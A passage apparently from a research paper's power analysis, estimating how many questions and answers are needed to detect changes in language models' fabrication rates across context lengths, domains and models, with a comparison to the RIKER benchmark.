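| Two lengths or two models with the same questions | 550 |
| Two domains, with nine answers to each question | 410 per domain |
| Whether length adds five points more for one model than another | about 1,100 |

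The second and fourth rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between the paired answers, and the fourth also assumes that the two models' changes are unrelated. The third row assumes that three models answer each question at three lengths, with ρ = 0.3.

By comparison, RIKER had 126 probe questions at 32,000 tokens and 180 at 128,000. For a model with a fabrication rate of around 20%, those questions give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about eight points if ρ is one third, or 13 points if failures always repeat. That is too few questions to show whether a typical model's four-point rise is real.

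With five domains, three lengths and three models, 410 questions per domain would mean about 2,050 questions and 18,450 answers. That is enough to compare domains, or to compare lengths for one model with all domains pooled. Checking whether the effect of length on a single model is five points larger in one domain than in another would take about 1,100 questions per domain, or 49,500 answers in total.

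Labelling that many answers by hand would be a large task, 15 times the size of TRIVIA+, but it is a modest one for a program. Judging by its token count, Roig's second study collected more than a million answers, many of them to the same questions.
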